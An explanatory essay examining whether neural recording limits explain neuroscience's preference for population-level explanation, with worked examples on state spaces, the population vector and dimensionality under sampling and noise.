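# Do recording limits explain why neuroscience favors population-level explanation?

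## Single neurons, populations and how brains are recorded

Neuroscientists explain behavior in two broad ways. A single-neuron explanation traces behavior to what identified neurons do and how they connect. A population-level explanation traces it to patterns of activity across many neurons and treats the identity of each neuron as secondary. Research on perception, decision-making and movement now leans heavily on the population level, and researchers often represent a mental process as the movement of a point through an abstract space. Some people suspect that population-level explanation prevails because neuroscientists can record only small, noisy samples of neurons, a view known as the recording-limits argument. Judging that argument requires knowing what a recording contains and what the two kinds of explanation disagree about.

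### Spikes and the instruments that catch them

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons at contacts called synapses. These signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the cell fires a spike (also called an action potential), an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels along the cell's output fiber to the next neurons. A neuron's spikes look much alike, so researchers mostly care about how many there are and when they occur. A firing rate is the number of spikes divided by the length of the time window, so four spikes in 200 milliseconds is a rate of 20 spikes per second.

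Neurons in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, fire irregularly. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, describe their spike trains as roughly Poisson, meaning that spikes arrive at random around an underlying rate. In a Poisson process the variance of a count equals its mean. A neuron with a true rate of 20 spikes per second therefore fires one spike on average in a 50-millisecond window, with a standard deviation of one, and is silent in about 37 percent of such windows. A single window thus gives a very poor estimate of the rate. The traditional remedy is to repeat the same trial a hundred times and average, which cuts the error tenfold. But averaging also removes whatever differed from trial to trial, which may be the interesting part of a hard decision. The alternative is to average over many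 neurons on a single trial, which works only if the instrument records many suitable neurons at once.

A fine electrode next to a neuron picks up its spikes directly, and an array has many such contacts. *From Neurons to Cognition* (Roth and Ding, 2020), a review of methods for rodents, gives typical yields of about 20 neurons for a microwire probe, 100 for a silicon probe and 300 for the newest dense probes. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues, 2025) reports 200 to 450 neurons from a 384-channel probe in monkeys. The preprint *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest yield of the three, about 1,139 neurons per session from two probes in a mouse.

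Each electrode contact picks up a mixture of voltages, and software has to sort the spikes into separate cells, sometimes merging two neurons into one. Electrodes also favor large neurons with high firing rates, as *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* (2020) points out. The recordings give only indirect evidence of how neurons are connected. If neuron Y tends to fire a millisecond or two after neuron X, then X may drive Y across a synapse; if they tend to fire together, a third cell may drive both. Trautmann and colleagues found correlations of this sort in about 0.73 percent of the pairs they recorded in monkey motor cortex. They call these pairs "putative" connections, which seems appropriate given the indirect evidence.

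Calcium imaging uses a microscope instead of an electrode. Researchers make neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does with each spike. They can then see the cells, including quiet ones, pick out a genetically defined type, and follow the same cell for days. But after a single spike, calcium decays with a time constant of 60 milliseconds, so the spikes of a fast-firing neuron blur together. Roth and Ding put the limit for inferring spikes accurately at a firing rate of about 25 per second.

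Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a standard method for studying people, measures changes in blood oxygen caused by local neural activity and does not detect individual neurons. According to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery* (2013), this response peaks four to five seconds after the neural event, and studies typically measure it in blocks of tissue, called voxels, several millimeters across.

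| Method | Neurons at once (typical) | Time resolution | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single electrode | One or a few | Under 1 ms | Nearly all of the surrounding circuit |
| Electrode array | About 20 to 450 per probe | Under 1 ms | Wiring; many small or slow-firing cells |
| Calcium imaging (two-photon) | 100 to 500 | 40 to 200 ms | Single spikes at high rates; voltage changes too small to cause a spike; most deep tissue |
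| fMRI | None individually | Seconds | Single neurons and single spikes |

None of these methods maps the connections between the cells it records. Researchers can image living tissue and then reconstruct the same piece under an electron microscope, but that is a separate and much more laborious process.

### Activity as a point in space

An experimenter records two neurons, A and B, and at some moment A fires at 13 spikes per second and B at 8. On a graph with A's rate on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the pair's activity at that moment is the point (13, 8). As the rates change, the point moves along a path called a trajectory. A third neuron adds a third axis, and 200 neurons need 200 axes. Nobody can draw that graph, but the arithmetic stays the same. The space with one axis for each recorded neuron is called the group's state space.

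Here is an invented recording of three neurons at five moments, in spikes per second.

| Moment | A | B | C | Position on the main line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 8 | 30 | −12 |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 22 | −6 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 23 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| 5 | 29 | 16 | 14 | 12 |

A mostly rises, C falls, and B wobbles upward. The five points could have landed anywhere in the three-dimensional space, but they lie close to a straight line. Dimension reduction is the search for such a simpler surface and for coordinates on it. The commonest method, principal component analysis (PCA), looks for the direction along which the points spread out most, then for the direction at right angles to it that takes up most of what remains, and so on. (In matrix terms, the directions are the eigenvectors of the neurons' covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues give the variance along each.)

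For these data the main direction weights the neurons in the proportions 2, 1 and −2. The average rates are 20, 10 and 20, so the position of any moment along the line is

position = [2(A − 20) + (B − 10) − 2(C − 20)] / 3.

Moment 1 has position (−14 − 2 − 20) / 3 = −12 on the line. We can estimate the three firing rates from this position by starting with each neuron's average and adding two-thirds of the position for A, adding one-third for B, and subtracting two-thirds for C. This gives rates of 12, 6 and 28, against true values of 13, 8 and 30, so one number approximates all three rates with errors of one or two spikes per second. Over all five moments, the line accounts for 360 of the 396 units of squared deviation from the average, or 91 percent. A second direction accounts for the other 36, so the points lie exactly in a plane and nearly on a line.

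That line is a simple neural manifold, the lower-dimensional surface on or near which recorded activity stays. Manifolds can also curve. Suppose the firing rates of two neurons depend on the direction a mouse is facing, one as 20 plus 10 times the cosine of the angle and the other as 20 plus 10 times the sine. As the mouse turns, the point moves around a circle. PCA finds two dimensions of equal variance, since a circle does not fit on a line, but the angle alone determines the point's position. Non-linear methods try to recover the angle. One of them, Isomap, links each point to its nearest neighbors and measures distance along the links.

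Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022), in *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, describe a similar real case. In a mouse circuit for head direction, activity during waking maps directly onto the direction the animal faces, while activity in non-dreaming sleep departs from that one-dimensional pattern. They caution that neuroscientists often use "manifold" for any low-dimensional structure, while mathematicians mean a space that looks flat in every small enough neighborhood. They also note that an experiment yields only a cloud of points, from which the surface must be inferred, and that PCA ranks directions by variance regardless of its source. Cortical neurons that fire faster also vary more, so the main directions can tilt toward their axes. If the invented recording had included a fourth neuron whose rate swung up and down by 30 spikes per second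 for unrelated reasons, the main direction would have pointed almost straight along that neuron's axis.

### Two views of what does the explaining

In 2021, David Barack and John Krakauer named the views behind the two kinds of explanation. The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, the physiologist who explained reflexes by chains of connected neurons. For example, when a leg extends, the neurons that drive the extensor muscle also excite inhibitory cells that quiet the neurons for the opposing flexor. Identifying the cells and their connections explains the reflex, and Sherringtonians expect to explain cognition the same way. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, who showed in the 1980s how a network of simple interconnected units can store memories collectively, as stable patterns into which the whole network settles. Hopfieldians explain cognition in terms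 of spaces that neural populations realize, and movement within those spaces or transformations between them.

Barack and Krakauer base their distinction between single-neuron and population views on levels of explanation. They reject as facile the idea that one side believes in neurons and the other in populations. A first-level explainer is what the explanation of a phenomenon refers to directly, and a second-level explainer accounts for the first-level one. In their example, a ball breaks a window. The ball's speed and momentum are first-level explainers of the break. How someone threw the ball explains its speed, so the throw is a second-level explainer. The throw is necessary to the full story, but explaining the ball's speed does not make it a direct explanation of the break.

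This lets each side accept everything the other has found about the brain, while still disagreeing about whether circuits or populations come first in the explanation. Sherringtonians can accept manifolds, as long as the specific circuit that produces a manifold is the primary explanation. Hopfieldians can accept neurons with striking responses, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves about. They regard such responses as products of the population and put them, along with wiring, at the second level.

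Barack and Krakauer side with the Hopfieldians, and their main reasons do not concern how many neurons anyone can record. They define cognition as computation over representations, which are states that are about something and can occur without their usual cause. The same wave of the hand may be a call for help or a greeting. They argue that if only individual neurons and their connections carry content, each meaning needs its own pathway, and the number of pathways grows unmanageably large. They concede that a single neuron can do more than critics once assumed, including respond when exactly one of two inputs is active, but they object that a separate circuit for every such combination does not scale.

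Another of their arguments seems weaker. They say the Hopfieldian view covers more cases, because any system that works neuron by neuron can also be described as movement through a neural space, while the reverse need not hold. That is true, but if every circuit has a state-space description, then finding one in a recording is no evidence that the circuit's details are secondary.

They also claim that trajectories through state space stay the same whichever neurons the experimenter samples. In the invented recording, three other neurons that followed the same underlying quantity would have received different weights but produced the same evenly spaced positions, apart from scale and sign. Whether real populations behave this way is an empirical question, and much of the recording-limits argument depends on the answer. In *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views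 on neural computations*, Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), who organized a 2023 conference session at which both men spoke, credited the rise of the Hopfieldian view partly to high-density recording and partly to the failure of single-cell activity to explain many cognitive phenomena.

### One decision, told both ways

Barack and Krakauer illustrate the contrast with a much-studied task. A monkey watches a patch of flickering dots, some of which drift together to the left or right, and reports the direction by moving its eyes to one of two targets. The choice is harder when fewer dots drift together.

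The Sherringtonian account explains decisions about motion cell by cell. Neurons in a visual area called MT respond to motion, some preferring leftward and others rightward. They send signals to the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where each neuron adds up the difference between leftward and rightward input over time. Its firing rate rises as the evidence accumulates. When the neurons for one target reach a threshold, the eyes move to that target.

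On the Hopfieldian view, an MT neuron matters because it contributes to a space, and the position of the whole population in that space represents the speed and direction of the dots. Many individual LIP neurons do not show the accumulation of evidence, but it appears when their activity is combined. In the prefrontal cortex, during a similar task, population activity moves through a space with one axis for the strength of the motion and another for the choice.

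For decades the data could not show even what happened on a single trial. Averaged over many trials, LIP activity rises as a smooth ramp, but a smooth average could also come from sudden jumps that occur at different moments on different trials. Steinemann and colleagues went after the single decision by recording 54 to 203 LIP neurons at once, in eight sessions with two monkeys. They combined the neurons into one number per moment in several ways, three of which matter most here:

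- They fitted weights so that the weighted sum of all the neurons would approximate a ramp ending at the eye movement.
- They took the first principal component of the population, with no hypothesis about decisions, which captured 44 percent of the variance.
- They ignored most of the neurons and took the plain average of those that respond to the place where one target stood, between 9 and 21 percent of each sample.

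The three signals looked alike on individual trials. Each fluctuated as a running total of noisy evidence should, with a spread across trials that grew over time, and each helped predict the monkey's choice and reaction time. The population's activity varied along more than one dimension (its participation ratio, an estimate of the effective number of dimensions, was 4.4), but one dimension was enough for the decision.

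This gives the Hopfieldian view some support, since almost any sensible weighting of the population recovers the decision. But a plain average of the target neurons did nearly as well as the full population, and the population analyses gave little sign that those neurons were special. Steinemann and colleagues call the ability to pick them out from their weights "remarkably poor". They had identified the target neurons with a separate test, in which the monkeys made eye movements to targets in various places. Another small group of LIP neurons responded to the direction of the dots about 100 milliseconds before the target neurons began to signal a choice. This group's activity correlated with the later activity of the target neurons, as expected if the target neurons were adding up its output. Steinemann and colleagues conclude that a state-space analysis would miss this arrangement unless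 the analyst already had a clear hypothesis.

This evidence comes from one area and one very simple kind of decision, and the link between the two groups of cells is a correlation, since nobody traced a synapse from one to the other. Not all decision signals divide so neatly by cell. In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2023) studied neurons whose responses during a decision differ widely. They jointly fitted the path of a shared population state on each trial and each neuron's tuning to that state. Their model describes single neurons and the population together, with the tuning of individual neurons shaping the population code.

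## The argument from recording limits and the historical record

Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, counts population-level analyses among the methods that now dominate much of neuroscience. The recording-limits argument is an attempt to explain that popularity away. It has three premises:

1. Neuroscientists could record only a small, noisy fraction of a brain's neurons, mostly without the wiring between them.
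2. Under those conditions they would have favored population summaries however the brain worked.
3. No independent evidence requires population-level explanation.

If the premises are true, the popularity of population-level explanation is no evidence that cognition works at the level of populations. It also follows that the reason for preferring such explanations no longer applies wherever researchers can record everything.

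Some neuroscientists support parts of this argument, though not always for the same purpose. In *From the neuron doctrine to neural networks*, Yuste (2015) writes that "investigators cannot make discoveries beyond those that their techniques reveal". He applies this principle to single-neuron explanation, which he thinks owes its long success to instruments that could record only one neuron at a time.

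### How little the recordings contain

The premise that recordings capture only a small fraction of neurons is hard to dispute. In a forum comment on electrode technology, Norman estimates that the mouse brain has about 100 million neurons and the human brain about 100 billion. By that estimate, the 1,139 neurons per session that Chang and colleagues recorded in mice are about one in 88,000. Blevins, Bassett and colleagues (2022), in *From calcium imaging to graph topology*, cite a larger sample of up to 10,000 neurons from 0.3 cubic millimeters of mouse brain, which is at most about one in 10,000. Researchers can record most of the neurons at once only in very small animals.

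The sample is even thinner for connections. Yuste estimates that an average pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type in the cortex, receives input from tens of thousands of other cells. If one pyramidal cell receives input from 20,000 cells, a random sample of one neuron in 10,000 would include about two of them. Real recordings capture more, because they cover a patch of tissue and neighboring neurons often connect, but they still miss nearly all of a given neuron's inputs.

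These conditions favor population summaries partly because averaging over neurons reduces noise, and partly because a single-neuron explanation depends on which cell drives which, and the recordings lack that wiring information. Findings about one particular cell are also hard to replicate, because an electrode in a second monkey records different cells from those in the first. Researchers can, however, look for the same pattern across the group in both animals.

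### Adoption, justification and the brain itself

The sentence "recording limits explain the population view" can express three claims that people often confuse. A claim about adoption concerns why neuroscientists took up the view. A claim about justification concerns whether their evidence supports it. A claim about the brain concerns whether cognition depends on patterns across many neurons, regardless of what anyone believes or can show.

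The history of the neuron doctrine shows that a method's limits can help explain why scientists hold a view without settling whether the view is true. The doctrine holds that the individual neuron is the unit of structure and function in the nervous system. Its main founder, the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, used a silver stain that Camillo Golgi had introduced in 1873. The stain colors a random subset of neurons completely and leaves the others invisible, so the colored neurons stand out as separate objects under the microscope. A skeptic in 1890 could have argued from the stain's limits that Cajal would have seen separate cells whether or not the nervous system consisted of them, because his method hid almost everything in between.

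Asking for more evidence would have been reasonable, but the skeptic would have been wrong about the brain's structure. Decades later, electron microscopes revealed narrow gaps between neurons at their synapses. So a method with a built-in bias helped people adopt a true belief about structure, even though the early justification for it was open to doubt. Using the stain did not guarantee that conclusion either, since Golgi himself defended the rival theory that neurons fuse into one continuous web.

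Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to infer that a belief is false from the way people came to hold it. The recording-limits argument, carefully stated, avoids the fallacy, because its conclusion is only that popularity is not evidence. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Treat the popularity of population-level explanation as an observation. Then

odds that cognition is population-level, given the popularity = prior odds × (chance of this popularity if it is) / (chance of this popularity if it is not).

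If neuroscientists would have favored population summaries however the brain worked, the popularity of those summaries is not evidence about how it works, and someone who started at even odds stays there. Now suppose the chance that they would favor population summaries is 90 percent if the brain works through populations, but 60 percent if a few identified cells run it, because population researchers would then have had some trouble. Even odds become 3 to 2, or a 60 percent probability that the brain works through populations. The popularity of population summaries is therefore still some evidence unless recording limits would have produced all of it.

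The calculation doesn't support the single-neuron view either. A ratio of 1 leaves initial beliefs unchanged, and the same reasoning applies to the popularity of any other view that the available instruments made easy to hold.

The premises don't support the conclusion about complete recording. People can adopt a description for one reason and keep it for another. A physicist who could track every molecule in a room would still want to know the temperature. Complete recording would end the preference for population-level explanation only if recording limits were the only reason for it. The premise that no independent evidence *requires* such explanation doesn't establish that, because an explanation can be useful, or the best available, even when no evidence requires it.

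### The single-electrode era

If recording limits led neuroscientists to favor population-level explanations, those explanations should have been most common when the limits were tightest. Until the last few decades, according to *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning*, electrophysiologists could record at most five neurons at once, typically with one, two or four electrodes. But the dominant explanations of that period were about single neurons.

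Yuste tells this history as a series of methods. The Golgi stain let anatomists see and draw whole, isolated cells. Sherrington introduced the idea of a receptive field, which at first meant the area of skin where a touch triggers a scratch reflex. Once physiologists could record from single nerve fibers, they found that different neurons responded to different stimuli, and the term came to mean the feature of the world that activates a neuron and so defines its function. One group found cells in the frog's retina that responded strongly to small moving objects and only weakly to stationary ones, and called them "bug detectors". In 1957 David Hubel introduced the tungsten microelectrode, which he and others used to map receptive fields throughout the brain.

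In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow published *Single units and sensation*, which proposed a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology. On Yuste's timeline, this is when the doctrine spread from anatomy and physiology to perception. Yuste follows the idea to its extreme, a "grandmother cell" at the top of the visual system whose firing is responsible for the perception of one's grandmother. Some findings fit the idea. Researchers found cells in the temporal cortex of monkeys and humans that responded to images of specific individuals, and others changed an animal's behavior by stimulating only one or a few cortical neurons.

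Yuste thinks it was natural for people who could study only one neuron at a time to believe that single neurons mattered most. *The Development and Analysis of Integrated Neuroscience Data* likewise says that researchers with single electrodes could ask only how individual neurons respond to stimuli and relate to behavior, and that many began to ask how neurons interact once they had arrays. Researchers' choice of which neurons to present may also have reinforced the belief that single neurons mattered most. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) say in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* that many older studies of the parietal cortex presented the rare neurons that responded cleanly to one variable as representative.

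This argument also starts from recording limits but reaches the opposite conclusion. It weakens the premise that partial access favors populations, and does so more than any disagreement about brains could, because the premise is itself about how scarce data affects what scientists believe.

The single-electrode data nonetheless held some evidence against the doctrine. Yuste asks how an investigator recording one neuron at a time, among hundreds of thousands or millions in an area, could be lucky enough to find the one that codes for a particular person's face. If the area has a million neurons and only one codes for the face, an experimenter who samples 100 at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. If 10,000 neurons respond to the face, the chance of finding at least one is about 63 percent. Finding such cells therefore suggests that many neurons respond to each face.

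The inference that many neurons respond to each face is sound. If only one cell responded to each face, an experimenter who showed 50 faces would still have only about a 1 in 200 chance of finding such a cell. But Yuste takes the result to mean that coding for a face is distributed across a large population, which doesn't follow. Ten thousand interchangeable neurons, each specialized for the same face, would produce the same finding, and each would be a grandmother cell.

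### Population ideas without population recordings

Scientists proposed population theories long before they could record from populations of neurons. In the 1930s Rafael Lorente de Nó argued that many circuits loop back on themselves, so activity can reverberate after the stimulus has gone. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first neural network model, in which each neuron sums its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Depending on the threshold, a neuron may need all its inputs to be active or only one. Networks of these neurons can carry out any operation of Boolean logic, and that logic is a property of the whole network's arrangement. In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that learning links neurons into groups, which he called cell assemblies, and that these groups produce memories and behaviors by activating one another in sequence.

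None of these people could have recorded an assembly. Yuste acknowledges that network models date from the 1940s but became testable only recently. The available instruments may explain why experimenters were slow to take up the theories, but they can't explain where the theories came from.

The recording-limits argument fits parallel distributed processing, a research program of the 1980s, especially poorly. David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues simulated networks of simple units in which knowledge lay in the strengths of many connections, and each unit could take part in representing many things. They could read off the activation of every unit and the strength of every connection, yet they still explained what their networks did by patterns across units.

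The case is limited, though, because the modelers had built their networks to work in a distributed way. It shows that population-level explanation can appeal to people who have no recording limits, but not that it is right for brains. In a letter replying to Yuste, Mikail Rubinov wrote that artificial networks had "largely not bridged the gap between elegant theory and neuroscientific observation". Yuste agreed, adding that he was not yet convinced that any biologically inspired network model had clearly been validated.

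The other awkward case comes from laboratory work in the 1980s, when Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues studied neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys that were reaching in different directions. Many neurons fired most for one preferred direction and less the further the movement was from it, so a single neuron was a poor guide to where the arm was going. To combine many neurons, the researchers gave each one an arrow along its preferred direction. They made the arrow longer the more the neuron's firing exceeded its baseline, and reversed it when the firing fell below. The sum of the arrows, which they called the population vector, pointed roughly in the direction of the reach.

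An invented example shows why this works. Four neurons prefer movements at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each fires at 20 spikes per second plus 10 times the cosine of the angle between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction. The monkey reaches at 30 degrees.

| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Above or below baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | +8.7 |
| 90° | 25.0 | +5.0 |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 |
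| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 |

The neuron that prefers 90 degrees fires at 25, but it would fire at the same rate for a reach at 150 degrees, so its rate alone can't identify the direction of the reach. The arrows at 0 and 180 degrees add up to 17.3 units along the horizontal axis, and the other two add up to 10 units along the vertical. The sum of all four arrows therefore points at 30 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 10/17.3.

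This calculation needs only each neuron's average rate for a given movement, so an experimenter can record the neurons one after another, on different days, and pool the data. *The Development and Analysis of Integrated Neuroscience Data* lists Georgopoulos's work among the single-electrode studies. Blevins and colleagues are therefore too strict when they write that researchers must record multiple neurons simultaneously to describe a population code. Pooling does lose the fluctuations that neurons share on a single trial. *Understanding Sensory Information Processing Through Simultaneous Multi-area Population Recordings* gives this correlated variability as an example of structure that researchers could recover only from simultaneous recordings.

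It is debatable which of the two views the population vector supports. The quantity that predicts the movement belongs to the group, but the sum works only because each neuron contributes its own preferred direction. A Sherringtonian could call it a vote among labeled cells. In either case, scientists limited to single electrodes had already seen that individual cells were ambiguous about direction, which gave them a reason to pool neurons.

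### What happened when recordings grew

Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, an online tally of record sizes, follows an earlier review in tracing simultaneous neural recording to 1929, when Matthews recorded from a nerve in a frog's leg. Multi-electrode work began around 1950. As Musacchio recounts, Stevenson and Kording surveyed 56 studies from about five decades in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011). The largest number of neurons recorded at once grew roughly exponentially, doubling every 7.4 ± 0.4 years.

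Stevenson and Kording projected in 2011 that physiologists would record on the order of 1,000 neurons at once within about 15 years. Fifteen years is two doublings, so the trend implied roughly 250 that year. The projection has held up well, since recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine. The pace may have picked up. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) reported a shorter doubling time than the 2011 paper had, and Stevenson's re-analysis then gave 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions.

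Stevenson and Kording also asked how this growth changes the analysis. They compared two ways of predicting a neuron's spikes, using data from motor and visual cortex. The traditional way relates each neuron to a stimulus or a movement and treats it independently of all the others, so recording more neurons does nothing for the prediction. The alternative adds a term for every other recorded neuron. In a common version of such a model, the expected number of spikes in a short window is

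exp(b + s + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …),

where b sets the baseline, s is the effect of the stimulus or movement, n₁ is the recent spike count of another neuron, and w₁ is the strength of its coupling. If w₁ is 0.1 and that neuron has just fired twice, the expected count rises by a factor of exp(0.2), or about 22 percent. With these coupling terms, accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Going from 100 neurons to 200 helped about as much as going from 50 to 100. Stevenson and Kording expected the gains to level off once a recording included most of the inputs that matter, and they saw the logarithmic pattern only in recordings that missed most of them.

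Larger recordings therefore favor models that use many neurons, but a model with a separate coupling for each pair of neurons is not a population-level explanation. It looks more like a wiring diagram, and seems closer to Sherrington than to Hopfield. Such a model is also difficult to fit because it has so many couplings: 200 × 199 = 39,800 for 200 neurons and 159,600 for 400, while the animal still works for only an hour or two. A model in which ten shared factors drive all the neurons needs only 2,000 weights for 200 neurons and 4,000 for 400. Stevenson and Kording described models with a few hidden factors, along with statistical methods that constrain parameters, as solutions to this problem. State-space analysis has since become central to the field.

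This gives the recording-limits argument some unexpected support. Limited data per parameter favors low-dimensional summaries, and recording more neurons tightens that limit unless the recordings also get longer. The limit would apply to any kind of brain. But the number of couplings does not determine whether a low-dimensional model will predict anything. If the shared factors were not there, a model built on them would fit badly, and researchers could detect this by testing it on held-out trials.

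Yuste directly links the shift toward population-level explanation to advances in recording. He writes that it is "not an accident" that the experiments with the strongest support for network properties used multineuronal techniques. He hoped these methods might bring about a scientific revolution of the kind the philosopher Thomas Kuhn described, with groups of neurons replacing single neurons as the basic units of brain function. The fact that neuroscientists moved toward populations as their recordings improved is the hardest one to reconcile with the recording-limits argument.

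Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, argues that tool development has played a minor role in the field's revolutions. In Kuhn's account, a new framework displaces an old one after anomalies pile up, and Parker holds that a technique causes such a shift only if it leads directly to new concepts. His example of a real shift is the replacement of "animal spirits", which supposedly flowed through hollow nerves and inflated the muscles, by electrical signaling. In one of Luigi Galvani's decisive experiments, which needed little equipment, he folded the cut end of a frog's nerve onto the muscle, without any metal, and the muscle contracted. By contrast, optogenetics, a method of controlling neurons with light, has transformed experiments, but in Parker's view neuroscientists have mostly used it to test ideas they already had.

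By that standard, electrode arrays did not cause a revolution, since Hebb had written about cell assemblies in 1949. Vaccari and colleagues describe anomalies in the motor cortex, where neurons seemed tuned both to high-level features of a movement, such as its trajectory and speed, and to low-level ones, such as muscle force and joint torque. The correlation between a cell's activity and the movement also changed over time. If each neuron signaled one thing, we would expect neither. Vaccari and colleagues cite both these anomalies and the new recording technology as reasons for the shift to populations. Lin and colleagues also credit both causes, and they list what the population view has not yet incorporated, including the different functions of distinct cell types and the circuit mechanisms that produce the spaces.

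I find the mixed account more convincing than either of the pure ones.

### Is a recording of ten thousand neurons still scarce?

A defender of the recording-limits argument can answer the historical objection by pointing out that recordings have improved but are still very poor. If the best sample today is 10,000 neurons from a mouse, recording all 100 million would take a little over 13 more doublings. That is 98 years at 7.4 years per doubling, or 60 years at the faster rate of 4.5. Even then, the recordings would not include the wiring. The conditions in the first premise have therefore held throughout the move toward population-level explanation.

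The defender still has to explain the single-electrode era, and can do so by specifying more carefully which limits favor which explanation. An experimenter with one electrode has no population to summarize, at least on any single trial, and so describes what that neuron responds to. An experimenter who records 500 neurons without knowing how they are connected can't trace their joint activity to a circuit, and so describes the joint activity. On this version of the argument, the single-neuron and population doctrines were both adaptations to the available instruments, and population-level explanation belongs to a period between observing one cell and observing every cell and connection.

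The reply is coherent, and the coupling models give it some support, because neuron-by-neuron models also gained from larger samples but couldn't be trusted as wiring diagrams while most inputs were missing. However, it changes the original premise, that scarce data favor population summaries, to the premise that an intermediate amount of data favors them, and the main support for this new premise is the history it was revised to fit. A fresh test would have to come from cases outside that history. If population-level explanation is a product of the middle period, it should become less common in studies of animals whose neurons researchers can record nearly completely and whose wiring they have mapped. The reply also doesn't account for Hebb, the parallel distributed processing group or Georgopoulos, who reached population ideas by other routes.

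Yuste's anatomical argument is one such route, and it bears on the premise that no independent evidence requires population-level explanation. He points out that most excitatory connections in the brain are weak, which is consistent with each neuron combining as many inputs as possible. A single Purkinje cell in the cerebellum probably receives input from as many as several hundred thousand granule cells, and many types of inhibitory neuron in the cortex connect to nearly every excitatory cell within reach. He concludes that the more connected neurons are, the less each one matters, and that individual neurons in the mammalian brain are "likely to be irrelevant" to overall circuit function.

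This evidence comes from anatomy, so limits on recording activity can't account for it. But wide connectivity doesn't seem enough to show that a single neuron is irrelevant. Synapses, unlike votes, don't all count equally, and a neuron might matter more because it contacts thousands of others. Yuste also cites experiments in which stimulating one neuron altered an animal's behavior, which is hard to reconcile with irrelevance. The anatomy makes explanations that depend on a single neuron less likely, but it doesn't require population-level ones.

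Some of the strongest advocates of the population view have asked for complete data, which is a further problem for treating that view as a stopgap for missing data. At a meeting of 25 scientists in England in late summer 2011, Yuste proposed developing technology to record "every spike from every neuron" in a neural circuit, as he recalls in *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative* (2017). He proposed this because he thinks a circuit's function may stay hidden until researchers can see many or most of its neurons, just as nobody can follow a film on a television screen by studying one pixel.

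If Barack and Krakauer are right that trajectories do not depend on the choice of neurons, however, today's recordings may already be good enough. xcorr frames the open question as how "holographic" the brain is, since every fragment of a hologram contains a blurred version of the whole picture. If the brain is similar, a sample of one neuron in 10,000 may be all that a population-level explanation needs. If the brain is more like Yuste's television, the population descriptions that neuroscientists now publish could be wrong about the population, even if cognition does work at that level.

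## What a small, noisy sample does to a population description

Whether a sample of one in every 10,000 neurons can represent the rest is partly a mathematical question. The recording-limits argument holds only if small, noisy samples produce a tidy population picture in any kind of brain. Such a picture is usually recognized by its low dimensionality.

### Counting dimensions

Researchers often measure dimensionality by the participation ratio. From the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix (the variances along the principal directions), they compute

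D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If activity varies by the same amount, λ, in each of k directions and not at all in any other, D = (kλ)² / (kλ²) = k. If it varies unequally in those directions, D is less than k. The invented three-neuron recording has 360 and 36 units of squared deviation along its two directions, so D = 396² / (360² + 36²), or about 1.2.

A shortcut avoids the eigenvalues. Their sum equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which are the neurons' variances, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all the entries. Suppose there are N recorded neurons, each with a variance of 1. The diagonal entries then add up to N, and so do their squares. The other N(N − 1) entries are correlations between pairs of neurons. If the squares of these correlations average m, then

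D = N² / [N + N(N − 1)m] = N / [1 + (N − 1)m].

Suppose m is 0.01, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.1 in magnitude. Ten such neurons have a dimensionality of about 9, 100 neurons have 50, and 1,000 neurons have 91. The dimensionality can't exceed 1/m, which is 100, however many neurons are recorded. Each new neuron adds one variance but also a correlation with every neuron already in the recording, so the same weak correlations lower dimensionality slightly among ten neurons and greatly among 1,000.

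A small sample therefore makes neurons look more independent than they are. An experimenter who recorded ten of these neurons would find nearly as many dimensions as cells, and would gain little from a population summary. A sample of 1,000 neurons from the same population has about one dimension for every 11 cells. This effect works against the premise that scarce data favor population descriptions, and it fits the history of the single-electrode era.

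Noise also raises the count. Suppose each neuron's measured rate includes independent noise with a variance of 1, as large as the variance of its signal. The noise doubles every diagonal entry and leaves the rest alone, because independent noise adds nothing to the covariance between two neurons. The formula becomes

D = (2N)² / [4N + N(N − 1)m] = N / [1 + (N − 1)m/4].

| Neurons recorded | D without noise | D with noise as large as the signal |
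|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 286 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 385 |
| Ceiling | 100 | 400 |

Recording more neurons does not remove the inflation, but averaging over repeated trials does. Averaging 100 repeats of each trial cuts the noise variance to 0.01 and brings the ceiling back down to about 102. But if researchers reduce each of K experimental conditions to one average pattern, the resulting K points span at most K − 1 dimensions, just as two points always lie on a line and three on a plane. An experiment with eight reaching directions can therefore give at most seven dimensions, however many neurons researchers record.

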